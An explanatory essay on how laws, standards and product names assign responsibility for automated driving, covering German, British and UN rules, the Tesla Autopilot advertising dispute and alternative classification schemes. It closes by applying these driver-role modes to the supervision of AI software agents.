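Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow "highly or fully automated" driving functions. These terms match the top two degrees in the German table of 2010, but the law does not number them. Whoever switches the function on is still legally the driver. The driver may look away from the traffic, but must take over without delay when the car signals them to, or when it is obvious that the function can no longer be used as intended.

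A second amendment, in 2021, allowed vehicles without a driver in operating areas approved by the responsible state authority. The law therefore restricts where the vehicle may drive, which the label "Level 4" alone would not do. It also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a maneuver it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, so the role resembles SAE's remote assistant, but it carries legal duties, such as contacting the passengers when the vehicle has put itself in a minimal risk condition.

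Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't use SAE's numbers either. To pass its self-driving test, a vehicle must have a feature designed to drive with nobody controlling the vehicle or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. It must also be able to drive this way safely and legally. The Act combines the two tests that caused trouble in California. The government decides whether a vehicle passes, and a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how it drives.

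A person who sits at the controls while such a feature drives is the user-in-charge. They can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, such as for speeding, but they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. Their immunity ends when they take control or when the time allowed for a handover runs out. The Act thus settles who is responsible between a request to take over and the response, which J3016 leaves to national law. For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

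| Situation | Person or company with the new role | Who compensates an injured person | Who answers for bad driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, with a driver (2017) | The driver, who may look away | The vehicle's keeper, through insurance; also the driver, unless they can show they weren't at fault | The driver, if they neglected their remaining duties |
| Germany, without a driver (2021) | The technical supervisor | The keeper, through insurance that must also cover the supervisor | Whichever of the keeper, supervisor and manufacturer neglected its own duties |
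| Britain, with someone at the controls | The user-in-charge | The vehicle's insurer | The authorised self-driving entity, through regulatory penalties |
| Britain, with no user-in-charge | The licensed operator | The vehicle's insurer | The authorised entity, and the operator if it failed in its oversight |

Under German law, a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable without proof of fault. Germany doubled the limits on this liability for automated driving, to 10 million euros per crash for deaths and injuries and 2 million for property. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay. Insurers in both countries can try to recover the money from a manufacturer whose product was at fault, so the injured person doesn't have to prove that the software made a mistake.

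The European Union also names its classes in words. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) concerns "fully automated vehicles", a name SAE reserves for Level 5. EU law had limited these vehicles to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, and the regulation lifts that limit for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. Its definitions of operational and tactical functions still closely follow J3016, so the EU has adopted much of SAE's vocabulary but not its level numbers.

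### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and the members of the EU, which will recognize one another's approvals. The other text, a global technical regulation, is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that each of these countries decides whether and how to adopt it.

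Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the legal process takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It would then enter into force at the end of January 2027.

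Both texts cover systems that can perform the whole driving task within a defined ODD, meaning Level 3 and above. A separate UN regulation covers driver assistance. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, cites J3016 for the boundary between driver assistance and automated driving, and states that a driver using such assistance remains responsible for controlling the vehicle.

The new rules contain few pass/fail tests and rely on three main duties. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft template by the law firm Sidley, describes these duties in detail.

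The first is a *safety management system*, the manufacturer's procedures for handling risk from early development until after the vehicles are on the road. The manufacturer must audit these procedures and have independent auditors do the same.

The second is a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is free of unreasonable risk. A manufacturer might claim that its car stops for pedestrians who step out at night. It would have to identify how the car could fail to stop, explain what prevents each failure, and support this with simulations, track tests and road tests. It would also have to show that its simulations are realistic enough to trust. The authorities can then ask for demonstrations or more tests.

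The third is *monitoring in service*. Manufacturers have to watch how their systems perform on the road, investigate and report safety problems, and update their hazard analysis with what they learn. Vehicles must record safety data for this purpose.

The general standard requires the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The template sets qualitative requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", rather than numerical thresholds. This lets one text cover both a motorway feature and a city robotaxi, but two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case.

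Working papers for the rules also divide features into two classes, ADSF-1 and ADSF-2. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), which summarizes a proposal from SAE, distinguishes them by whether the fallback can require a human user. ADSF-1 therefore corresponds to Level 3, and ADSF-2 would include both Level 4 and Level 5. SAE proposed that both classes must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules, because the draft guidance implied that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard. Another working paper from UNECE, the UN body behind the rules, recommended omitting an explanation of how the two classes reach a mitigated risk condition, because the experts hadn't fully explored the differences.

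The template has no automatic effect in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and federal safety standards must be specific and objective. Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations, though the text may still influence them. China has moved faster. At a UNECE meeting in January 2026, its representative described a national regulation based on the draft template but with more detailed provisions.

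The UN rules cover vehicle safety and leave compensation to national law. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility shouldn't pass to the user while the system is driving. It also wants the duties of the "fallback user" to be the same across legal systems. At present, a driver who crosses a border could have a different legal position while doing the same thing in the same car.

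### What a law on agent levels would have to define

Regulators in several countries used SAE's levels to draw the same line between systems that a driver supervises and systems that do all the driving. The levels don't specify who pays after a crash or how safe a car has to be, so every jurisdiction that needed rules on these questions wrote them separately.

Companies also have an incentive to stay just below the line, as in the Level 2 loophole. Replacing the numbers with roles doesn't remove that incentive, since a British carmaker can also avoid the 2024 Act's requirements by designing its system for a driver who monitors it. But role-based laws do make it clearer what the person must do and when their responsibility ends.

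A legislature that wanted developers to report incidents involving agents at, say, Level 4 or above would face the same problem, and would first have to decide what the level applies to. An agent may ship with approval required before every action, then run unsupervised after the user changes one setting. If the level depends only on the default setting, a developer can stay below the threshold by shipping the agent with approvals switched on. If it depends on the setting in use, the developer may not know which agents it has to report on.

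The law would also need to define an incident. NHTSA could build its order around a crash, which is a physical impact at a particular moment, and ask whether the system was engaged in the 30 seconds before it. If an agent deletes the wrong customer records, the harm may not be visible until someone looks for them a month later, after the agent has finished dozens of other jobs. Legislators would have to specify which kinds of harm count, how far back a company must look, and whether it must report a mistake that a person caught in time.

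Finally, somebody has to be responsible for each duty. With an agent, the candidates include the company that trained the model, the company that built the product, the employer that let the agent use company accounts, and the employee who typed the request. "Level 4" doesn't identify which of them must answer the agent's questions or compensate a customer. Britain's approach would be a useful starting point because it requires a named company to answer for the system's behavior and a licensed operator to be on duty when no user is.

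## Product names and what buyers believe

Few drivers read a standard or a statute before they switch on a feature, but they usually know the feature's name. Section 7 of J3016 lists popular words that SAE International rejects. Some are imprecise, and people often misapply others to Level 1 and 2 features.

| Word | SAE's objection |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | Robotics and AI researchers used it for systems with the ability and authority to make their own decisions. It has since become a loose synonym for "automated", which hides whether a vehicle depends on outside help. Some people use it only for Level 5, others for every level. |
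| Self-driving | It can mean that no driver is present, that no user is performing the driving task, or that a system is performing any part of it. |
| Unmanned | It suggests an empty vehicle, but doesn't distinguish one that a remote driver operates from one that drives itself. |
| Robotic | It fits any automation, so it conveys nothing about a particular system. |
| Automated (or autonomous) vehicle | It describes the car instead of the driving, although a person may also drive the same car. |
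| Control, as in "the driver has control" | Lawyers and engineers use it differently, and "the driver does not have control" may wrongly suggest that no human has any authority. |

The word "self-driving" can mean that a car automates any part of the driving, which would include a car with adaptive cruise control. It can also mean that the car has no driver at all, which would exclude a Tesla with its owner supervising.

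SAE recommends "Level 2 driving automation system-equipped vehicle" instead, with "engaged" replacing "equipped" when the system is on. The term is precise, but carmakers are unlikely to use it in advertisements. SAE doesn't always follow its own advice. Its article announcing a new consumer chart described Level 5 as "full vehicle autonomy".

### A chart for consumers

SAE International dates the first version of that chart to 2016. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* traces it to the 2014 summary and describes the older versions as better suited to engineers than to ordinary drivers.

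SAE redesigned the chart in 2019 with input from insurers, the American Automobile Association, the Transportation Research Board and people who rode in automated vehicles at a demonstration day in Florida. The new chart starts with what the person in the driver's seat has to do. It groups Levels 0 to 2 as "driver support", where that person is driving even with their feet off the pedals, and Levels 3 to 5 as "automated driving".

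This explains the driver's job much more clearly than the level names do. But it helps only buyers who know their feature's level, and carmakers usually advertise a brand name such as "Autopilot" or "Super Cruise" without stating the level.

### What drivers infer from a name

IIHS, the research body that rates carmakers' safeguards, also studied the effect of these brand names. It surveyed 2,005 US drivers by telephone, in October and November 2018 according to Sumagaysay's *Study* (2019). The resulting paper, *What's in a name?* (2020), reports that interviewers asked each driver about two of five names, chosen at random. All five names belonged to Level 2 systems, and the interviewers didn't name the carmakers.

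InsideEVs' *IIHS* reports that 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% for Nissan's ProPilot Assist and 27% for Cadillac's Super Cruise. The share was no higher than 33% for the other two names, Traffic Jam Assist and Driving Assistant Plus, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*. More people also thought it was safe to read a book or send a text with Autopilot than with the other systems. Six percent thought they could take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

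About 800 people answered for each name (2,005 × 2/5), so the margin of error is roughly 3.5 percentage points and chance is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. Tesla's reputation is a better explanation. Autopilot had been in the news for years by 2018, and many respondents must have known it was Tesla's system. The survey therefore measured the effect of a famous brand as well as the effect of the word "Autopilot".

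The Super Cruise result is odd because Cadillac designed that system for hands-off driving. Most respondents apparently expected less of it than it offered. A name can also lead people to underestimate a system, though this is less dangerous than overestimating it.

In *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, drivers rated who was responsible for steering, speed control and monitoring under each of 13 terms, from 1 (entirely the human) to 7 (entirely the vehicle). In several cases, the ratings didn't match the technical definitions, so choosing an engineering term over a brand name doesn't guarantee that drivers will understand it.

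### Whether experience corrects the name

AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* suggests that driving a car may not immediately correct what a misleading name has led people to believe. The researchers briefly trained 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system, then let them drive a car that had one. All of them used the same system, but some were told it was called "AutonoDrive" and got training that stressed what it could do, while others were told it was called "DriveAssist" and got training that stressed its limits and the driver's job.

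The two groups understood the system differently before the drive, and many of the differences persisted afterwards. Some grew. A short drive gives the system few chances to fail, so a driver who expects too much of it may see nothing that corrects that belief.

Because the name and the training changed together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name. Either side in the argument over Autopilot can cite it as support. A carmaker can partly make up for a bad name with good instructions if balanced information improves understanding, but those instructions have to reach the driver early if the first impression lasts after a drive.

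Evidence about drivers' behavior is even weaker. According to WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe*, the federal safety regulator reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 467 in which Autopilot was believed to be in use, 13 of them fatal. These figures don't show how many of the drivers would have watched the road more closely if the feature had a different name.

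### From Munich to Sacramento

A German competition watchdog, the Wettbewerbszentrale, brought one of the first major cases. In July 2020, a regional court in Munich ruled that Tesla had misled buyers with phrases such as "Autopilot included" and "full potential for autonomous driving", because they suggested the car could drive without human intervention. This first-instance ruling was open to appeal. Tesla has fought off similar allegations in some countries, according to InsideEVs.

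In 2022, California passed a bill by state senator Lena Gonzalez that bars carmakers and dealers from naming or describing a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think it makes the car autonomous. The law, which took effect in 2023, also requires them to give buyers a separate notice of what the feature can and can't do.

The California DMV began investigating Tesla's advertising in 2021 and filed accusations against the company's manufacturer and dealer licenses in November 2023. Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims* reports that the department relied on the new law as well as older consumer statutes. The department also argued that fine print elsewhere doesn't excuse a misleading name. One of its two planned witnesses was a legal expert who sits on SAE's automated driving committee.

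After a five-day hearing in July 2025, administrative law judge Juliet Cox proposed a decision that November. Her findings, quoted in Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, treat the two names differently.

| Tesla's wording | Tesla's argument | The judge's finding |
|---|---|---|
| "Autopilot" | An aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot | Not plainly false, but ambiguous in a way that misleads; a reasonable person could think constant attention unnecessary |
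| "Full Self-Driving Capability" | No reasonable person would take it literally | "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual" |
| Trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" | A statement about the future | Misleading, because Tesla wrote it in the present tense |

Widen and Koopman had used the last phrase to argue that Tesla was testing a Level 4 system. A statement about what a product will eventually do may be good evidence of design intent, and therefore of its SAE level, but still mislead someone buying the product today.

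The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. On 16 December 2025, the California DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026, the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licenses.

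### Tesla's defense

Tesla had sued the DMV four days earlier to overturn the finding. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla mainly argues that it repeatedly states in its marketing and manuals that the systems aren't autonomous and need constant supervision, and that nobody can buy or use them without seeing those warnings. Tesla also says the DMV never proved that any California consumer was confused. No ruling in the suit has been reported.

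The point about warnings is serious because the IIHS asked people about a name over the telephone, while an owner has also seen the instructions. Lahucik (2019) reported in *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety* that even the institute's president agreed that Tesla's manual clearly calls Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature", but he added that the message hadn't reached everyone.

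Even a poll that Tesla commissioned for the case found that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. That is too many, because a Level 2 feature needs every driver to watch the road.

Tesla's comparison with aircraft is weaker. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, testified as an expert witness against Tesla in a 2025 jury trial that the word "autopilot" breeds "inappropriate confidence" because autopilot works so well in aviation, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla to Fight California's Claim It Overhypes Autopilot* (2025). Tesla is right about what an aircraft's autopilot does, but pilots train to supervise one, and car buyers mostly know the word from its reputation.

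Tesla also argues that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. This is irrelevant to what buyers understood, though it may be a fair complaint about the regulator. According to Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes After California DMV, Suing Over False Advertising Decision*, the company also argues that "Autopilot" isn't unambiguously false. The judge had accepted that, but objected to the name because it was ambiguous.

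Buyers seeking refunds from Tesla have had less success than the regulator. They accuse the company of falsely stating on its website that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that they couldn't sue as a class because they couldn't show that every member had seen the statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was false, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider.

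The same month, Tesla began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites while keeping "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the US. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes the change as a way to help win approval in more European countries. Dutch regulators had approved a more restrictive version in April, stating that a car using it "is not self-driving".

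### Banning a word or defining it

China's industry ministry called carmakers to a meeting in April 2025 and told them to describe their systems' limits clearly and not to exaggerate. A few weeks earlier, three people had died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. The ministry reportedly also told carmakers to replace terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements with "combined assisted driving", which is close to the name for Level 2 in China's national standard.

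Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offences. The first is committed when a business uses a protected term to sell a vehicle that has not passed the self-driving test. The government can choose which terms to protect, and in 2025 it consulted on a list that included "self-driving" and "driverless". The second offence covers marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself. It could apply to an invented brand name that is not a protected term.

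SAE avoids the term "self-driving" because it has too many meanings. Britain instead gives it one legal meaning and punishes other commercial uses. Britain's approach is probably better for consumers, since people will keep using the term whether or not engineers do.

### "AI employees"

Companies that sell software agents often name them after jobs. Cognition introduced its programming agent, Devin, in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Artisan, a start-up that sells "AI employees" for sales work, put up billboards telling companies to stop hiring humans. These names imply how much supervision the product needs as well as what it can do, because a manager doesn't normally check everything an employee does. A customer who hires an "autonomous engineer" might reasonably expect to read the finished program but not every change along the way.

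Analysts have mostly complained that products sold as agents lack the capabilities the name implies. In June 2025, the research firm Gartner criticized "agent washing", which is selling existing chatbots, assistants and scripted automation as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents offered real ones. The Tesla dispute was about who had to watch the road, since the software did steer the car. An agent could likewise meet Gartner's standard and still have a name that leads people to supervise it too little.

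US regulators have also focused on whether products do what sellers promise. In February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. That August, the FTC sued Air AI over its claims about earnings and refunds, and its claim that its conversational AI could replace human sales staff. The Presto and Nate cases, in which hidden workers did much of the job, also concerned false claims about what the software could do.

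None of these cases turned on how closely the customer had to supervise the product, which was the central issue with Autopilot.

### Whether "agent" changes how people check

Some evidence suggests that labels for software affect trust. In experiments published in 2022, Markus Langer and colleagues used different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence", to describe automated decision systems to people. The term changed how complex people thought the systems were and how they evaluated them. But reading a short description is very different from working with an agent for weeks, and trust isn't a measure of how carefully someone checks an agent's work.

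Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost. They could give two groups the same agent, call it an "assistant" for one group and an "autonomous engineer" for the other, and plant one serious error in each person's results. They would have to train both groups identically, which the AAA Foundation did not do. If 90% of the first group and 80% of the second would catch the error, a study with about 200 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

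The most directly applicable lesson from cars is that a product's name can contradict the role the manual assigns to the driver. Under J3016, carmakers should explain a feature's limits and proper use in places such as the owner's manual, and the judge in California could compare Tesla's brand names with a driver's duty that Tesla had written down. Few agents come with an equivalent document. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't specify whether the user should check every action, only the payments or just the final result, so the user may have no assigned role for the name to contradict.

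A name can also become wrong after the sale. A booking agent sold as "supervised" would no longer fit that description once its user turned on automatic approval and stopped watching.

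## Classifications proposed in place of the six levels

A brand name can mislead drivers about their role, and an SAE number doesn't indicate it. Several engineers and researchers have therefore proposed other classifications, most of which regroup the features J3016 covers by what the person in the car has to do.

### Eyes and hands

Mobileye, the supplier that advertises "Level 2+", presented its own scheme at the CES trade show in 2023. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, said that the SAE levels are "good for engineers" but that products need different language, according to Mobileye (2023). Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2023), in *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles*, ask whether the driver must watch the road, whether the driver's hands must stay on the wheel, whether there is a driver at all, and whether the car must be able to reach a safe stop by itself. Four classes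 result:

- **Eyes-on/hands-on:** basic assistance, including lane keeping and emergency braking.
- **Eyes-on/hands-off:** the car drives and the driver supervises.
- **Eyes-off/hands-off:** the driver can do something else until the feature reaches its operating limits.
- **No driver:** a robotaxi, with a remote operator for situations it can't resolve.

The second class separates hands-free driving from the rest of Level 2. The third merges Level 3 with Level 4 features for privately owned cars, because Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz consider stopping in the lane unsafe and think any car that lets its driver look away should be able to reach the shoulder on its own. They also call an eyes-off feature limited to 40 mph "not useful", since the driver has to take over whenever traffic speeds up. They set the minimum at freeway driving up to 80 mph.

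These are requirements for a good product, which J3016 deliberately leaves out. As a result, a Level 3 car that can only stop in its lane has no proper class, because its driver may look away but the car fails the stopping requirement for eyes-off driving.

The merger also leaves unclear whether the driver may sleep. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz want a qualified driver in the seat for cases such as a police officer directing traffic around a stationary car, but the term "eyes-off" doesn't make clear that the driver must stay awake. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the proposal, which gives a separate class to eyes-on/hands-off systems such as its SuperVision product. In a separate guide, Mobileye still explains eyes-off driving as SAE Level 3.

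### Who answers for safety

*A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2021) starts from the driver's responsibilities, including some unrelated to driving.

| Mode | The person's job | The person's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drive | As in an ordinary car |
| Supervised | Watch the road and take over instantly | Responsible, unless a reasonable driver couldn't have corrected the car's mistake |
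| Automated | Ignore the driving, but see to seat belts, cargo and the aftermath of a crash | Only for those other duties |
| Autonomous | None | None |
| Road testing | Supervise an immature system, after special training | The testing organization is responsible for safety |

The last mode addresses the Level 2 loophole because it applies to any immature system, whatever its maker calls it. Koopman thinks ordinary owners can't safely supervise a car that turns at intersections, so such a car is probably a test vehicle. By that standard, customers who use Tesla's Full Self-Driving are road-testing it.

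His later essay *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) offers regulators a milder option. It defines "Level 2+" as a Level 2 feature that can also change roads at an intersection or interchange, and proposes the same rules for it as for Level 3. A car that only changes lanes would stay at Level 2.

In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman reduce the modes to four for assigning liability: conventional, supervisory, autonomous and testing. Koopman explains in the Center for Auto Safety's *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen* that the mode changes from conventional to supervisory once a car steers on a sustained basis, because the person is then supervising it.

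The weak point of Koopman's classification is Level 3, which he places under "supervised", a category that requires the driver to watch the road. He reads J3016 as requiring a Level 3 driver to monitor the car and take over even without notice. This overstates the duty, because J3016 doesn't require a fallback-ready user to watch the road. A driver who watched it anyway, as Koopman instructs, would get little benefit from a Level 3 feature.

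### Driver, user or passenger

BASt, the German institute whose 2010 table became the model for J3016, has since written a shorter version for the public. It classifies driving by the role the person in the driver's seat has at the moment.

In *assisted* mode (Levels 1 and 2), the person in the vehicle is the driver and must monitor the system and the road. In *automated* mode (Level 3), they are a user who can do other things but must respond to a request to take over. In *autonomous* mode (Levels 4 and 5), they are a passenger. BASt's *User communication* gives Tesla Autopilot, Audi's traffic jam pilot and the driverless buses in the town of Monheim as examples of these modes.

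Shi writes in *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety* that the modes are fully compatible with J3016 because only the point of view changes. Shi also wants campaigns to explain correct use instead of publicizing misuse, because publicizing misuse can make it seem normal. For a takeover, Shi advises drivers to get their bearings in traffic before switching the system off. Euro NCAP and the German motoring association ADAC already use the modes.

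BASt's three modes can't convey operating limits. A Level 4 motorway feature and a robotaxi both make the person a passenger, but the motorway feature could strand someone without a license when the motorway ends. Newly Possible handles this by classifying trips by why the person must drive if prompted. On one type, it is "in order to maintain safety", and on another it is only to reach the destination. A smaller problem is that BASt's labels "automated" and "autonomous" sound alike but assign different duties.

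### Warnings and emergency braking

J3016 excludes warnings and emergency braking. Shi, Gasser and colleagues (2020), in *The Principles of Operation Framework*, argue that this makes important safety functions hard to see. They classify functions by how they act on the car:

- **Principle A** informs or warns the driver.
- **Principle B** automates driving on a sustained basis.
- **Principle C** intervenes briefly when a crash is likely.

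The SAE levels subdivide only Principle B. *Comprehensive Definitions for Automated Driving and ADAS*, an earlier paper by Gasser, Frey and colleagues, gives Principle C its own three levels. At level alpha, the function strengthens or corrects the driver's action, for example by adding brake pressure. At beta, it performs an action the driver failed to take, as automatic emergency braking does. At gamma, it takes complete control and manages the return of control to the driver. The levels apply both to imminent collisions and to less immediate dangers, such as a driver who has stopped responding.

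The framework extends J3016 more than it competes with it. SAE International cites it in section 8.13 and places the six levels under Principle B. The framework covers more functions than any other scheme, but its letters don't help a driver, because "B" includes both a feature that needs constant supervision and a car with nobody in it.

### Two classes

Lex Fridman, then a researcher at MIT, proposed only two classes in 2018: "shared autonomy", in which a human remains responsible, and "full autonomy", in which the machine is. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) suggests a similar division in plainer words, with "driving" for technology designed for a driver in the seat and "riding" for technology meant to work without one.

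Seppelt and colleagues doubt that designers can cleanly divide driving into the parts J3016 uses. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes while the driver responds to hazards, but responding to hazards also requires steering and braking. They also argue that people watch the road less well when they aren't controlling the car. Their two classes avoid assigning the person only part of the driving task.

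The drawback is that a Level 3 system falls into the same class as cruise control. An owner who may legally read in a traffic jam would learn from the classification only that they are "driving".

### The same four products under each scheme

| Scheme | Adaptive cruise control | Hands-free motorway assistance | Level 3 traffic-jam system | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
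| Mobileye | Eyes-on/hands-on | Eyes-on/hands-off | Eyes-off/hands-off, if it can reach the shoulder | No driver |
| Koopman (five modes) | Assistive | Supervised | Supervised | Autonomous |
| Widen and Koopman (four modes) | Conventional | Supervisory | Supervisory | Autonomous |
| BASt | Assisted | Assisted | Automated | Autonomous |
| Principles of Operation | B | B | B | B |
| Two classes | Driving, or shared autonomy | Driving, or shared autonomy | Driving, or shared autonomy | Riding, or full autonomy |

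The Principles of Operation don't separate these products, but every other scheme puts the robotaxi in a class without a driver. The schemes differ most on the traffic-jam system. BASt gives it a separate mode, Koopman groups it with hands-free assistance, and Mobileye groups it with more capable cars that can always stop safely. As a result, the person in the car may look away from the road as BASt's user but not as Koopman's supervisor.

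The schemes also differ in how they classify hands-free assistance. BASt groups it with cruise control because the driver is responsible for both. Koopman separates them because he expects drivers to lose attention once the car takes over the steering. His grouping marks the point where the driver's duty becomes hard to perform, though BASt's describes that duty more simply.

### The objection to a ladder

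Besides objecting to the labels, Stayton and Stilgoe argue that numbered levels support a myth in which automation increases steadily, replaces human work directly and continues until no people are left in the system. This makes Level 5 look like the natural goal, although they think every real system will need constraints. They write that a car that can handle Phoenix would struggle in Rome or New Delhi.

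The levels also focus attention on the car's sensors and computing power rather than its surroundings. In 2020, people described both Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and slow shuttles on dedicated infrastructure at Heathrow Airport as "Level Four". London's Victoria Line has used simple automation in a tightly controlled environment since 1968. On the road, maps, digital connections and predictable behavior by cyclists and pedestrians could also make driving easier to automate, but none of them raises a car's level.

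J3016 answers the criticism of the ladder by saying that the levels are only nominal, but Stayton and Stilgoe had already objected, rightly, that people don't understand numbered categories that way. J3016 has a better answer to the criticism about infrastructure, because a full usage specification would distinguish the Heathrow shuttle from the Arizona minivan.

A year after the critique, the 2021 edition of SAE J3016 added terms for remote assistance, but the amount of human help still doesn't affect the automation level.

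Instead of proposing new classes, Stayton and Stilgoe want developers to describe the places, infrastructure and road rules a system depends on, and policymakers to ask who pays and who benefits. This information would help a city decide whether to allow a service, but it would be harder to use in a crash-reporting rule, which has to define clearly which vehicles it covers.

### What lay people understand

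People without training seem to think in fewer than six levels. In *Constructing a mental model of automation levels*, 25 participants grouped cards describing driving automation. The researchers found three levels: functions that don't steer or control speed, everything from assisted to automated driving, and autonomous driving. The middle level therefore doesn't separate features that need supervision from features that don't, which is the distinction drivers most need to make.

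A larger study, *Levels of driving automation from a user's perspective*, had 247 people rate on a seven-point scale how automated 20 functions were, then looked for groups in the ratings. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, cite this line of research as evidence that people use fewer, broader categories than SAE does.

Seppelt and colleagues tested whether plainer wording helps people understand driving automation. In July 2018, 292 people completed an online survey that gave them either SAE's terms and definitions or a plainer set. For each type of automation, they ticked which tasks they would still perform, such as steering or monitoring the environment, and got a score out of five. The average was 2.77, compared with the 2.5 expected from ticking the five boxes at random.

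The plainer terms scored significantly higher for two of the six types, lower for two and about the same for the other two. "Assisted driving" scored higher than SAE's "driver assistance", but "conditional self-driving" scored lower than "high driving automation". "Supervised driving", which comes closest to stating a duty, scored 2.63, no better than "partial driving automation". This may be because the phrase doesn't specify who supervises whom.

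The comparison was biased toward the plainer terms because the researchers had tried three sets and used the highest-scoring term for each type. The definitions differed as well as the names, and the respondents' average age was over 60.

Czupi and Shi tested fuller instructions by showing 37 people videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. One group saw descriptive names and, for most systems, a reminder such as "Please supervise and correct". The other group saw marketing-style names, such as "Ultimate Pilot", without reminders.

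| Question | Correct with descriptive names and reminders | Correct with marketing names |
|---|---|---|
| What is your role? | 73% | 50% |
| Who performs the driving task? | 68% | 53% |
| How may you behave? | 68% | 51% |
| Which activities, such as napping, are allowed? | 53% | 44% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the last was not. The benefit was especially large for hands-free Level 2, where people can easily assume that they don't have to supervise because their hands are free. Even so, only 6 of the 19 people in the better-informed group, and nobody in the other group, could put the system names in order of automation.

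The participants all worked for BASt, though not in automotive engineering, and had just read its explanation of the three modes. They watched videos instead of driving. The names and reminders changed together, so the study can't separate their effects.

A stated duty very probably conveys more to a driver than a bare SAE number, though neither experiment compared the two. "Please supervise and correct" contains part of the definition that a driver would have to learn to understand "Level 2". The two experiments also suggest that a short instruction works better than a new category name. NHTSA's chart keeps the numbers but prints "You drive, you monitor" beside Levels 0, 1 and 2, which makes it obvious that the driver stays responsible at all three.

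### Duties for four agent set-ups

BASt's and Koopman's modes are the strongest alternatives for agents, because they describe what people have to do and don't depend on steering wheels or lanes. Feng and colleagues already name their agent levels after the user's role, and the British and UN rules define vehicle classes partly by whether a person has a role. The table applies the two sets of modes to the agent that books business trips.

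| Set-up | BASt | Koopman | The duty in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests only | Assisted | Assistive | Choose the flight and book it yourself |
| Acts after approval | Assisted if the traveler checks every step; closer to automated if the agent asks once | Supervised | Check the date, price and refund terms before approving |
| Acts and reports | No good match | Automated | Read the report today and cancel anything wrong |
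| Acts unattended | Autonomous | Autonomous | No checks; the agent contacts the travel desk if it has a problem |

The label "supervised" only partly fits an agent that needs approval before it acts. A car keeps going if its supervising driver does nothing, whereas an agent waiting for approval to book a flight does not book it. Inaction is therefore safer with the agent, but this advantage is lost if the user approves carelessly.

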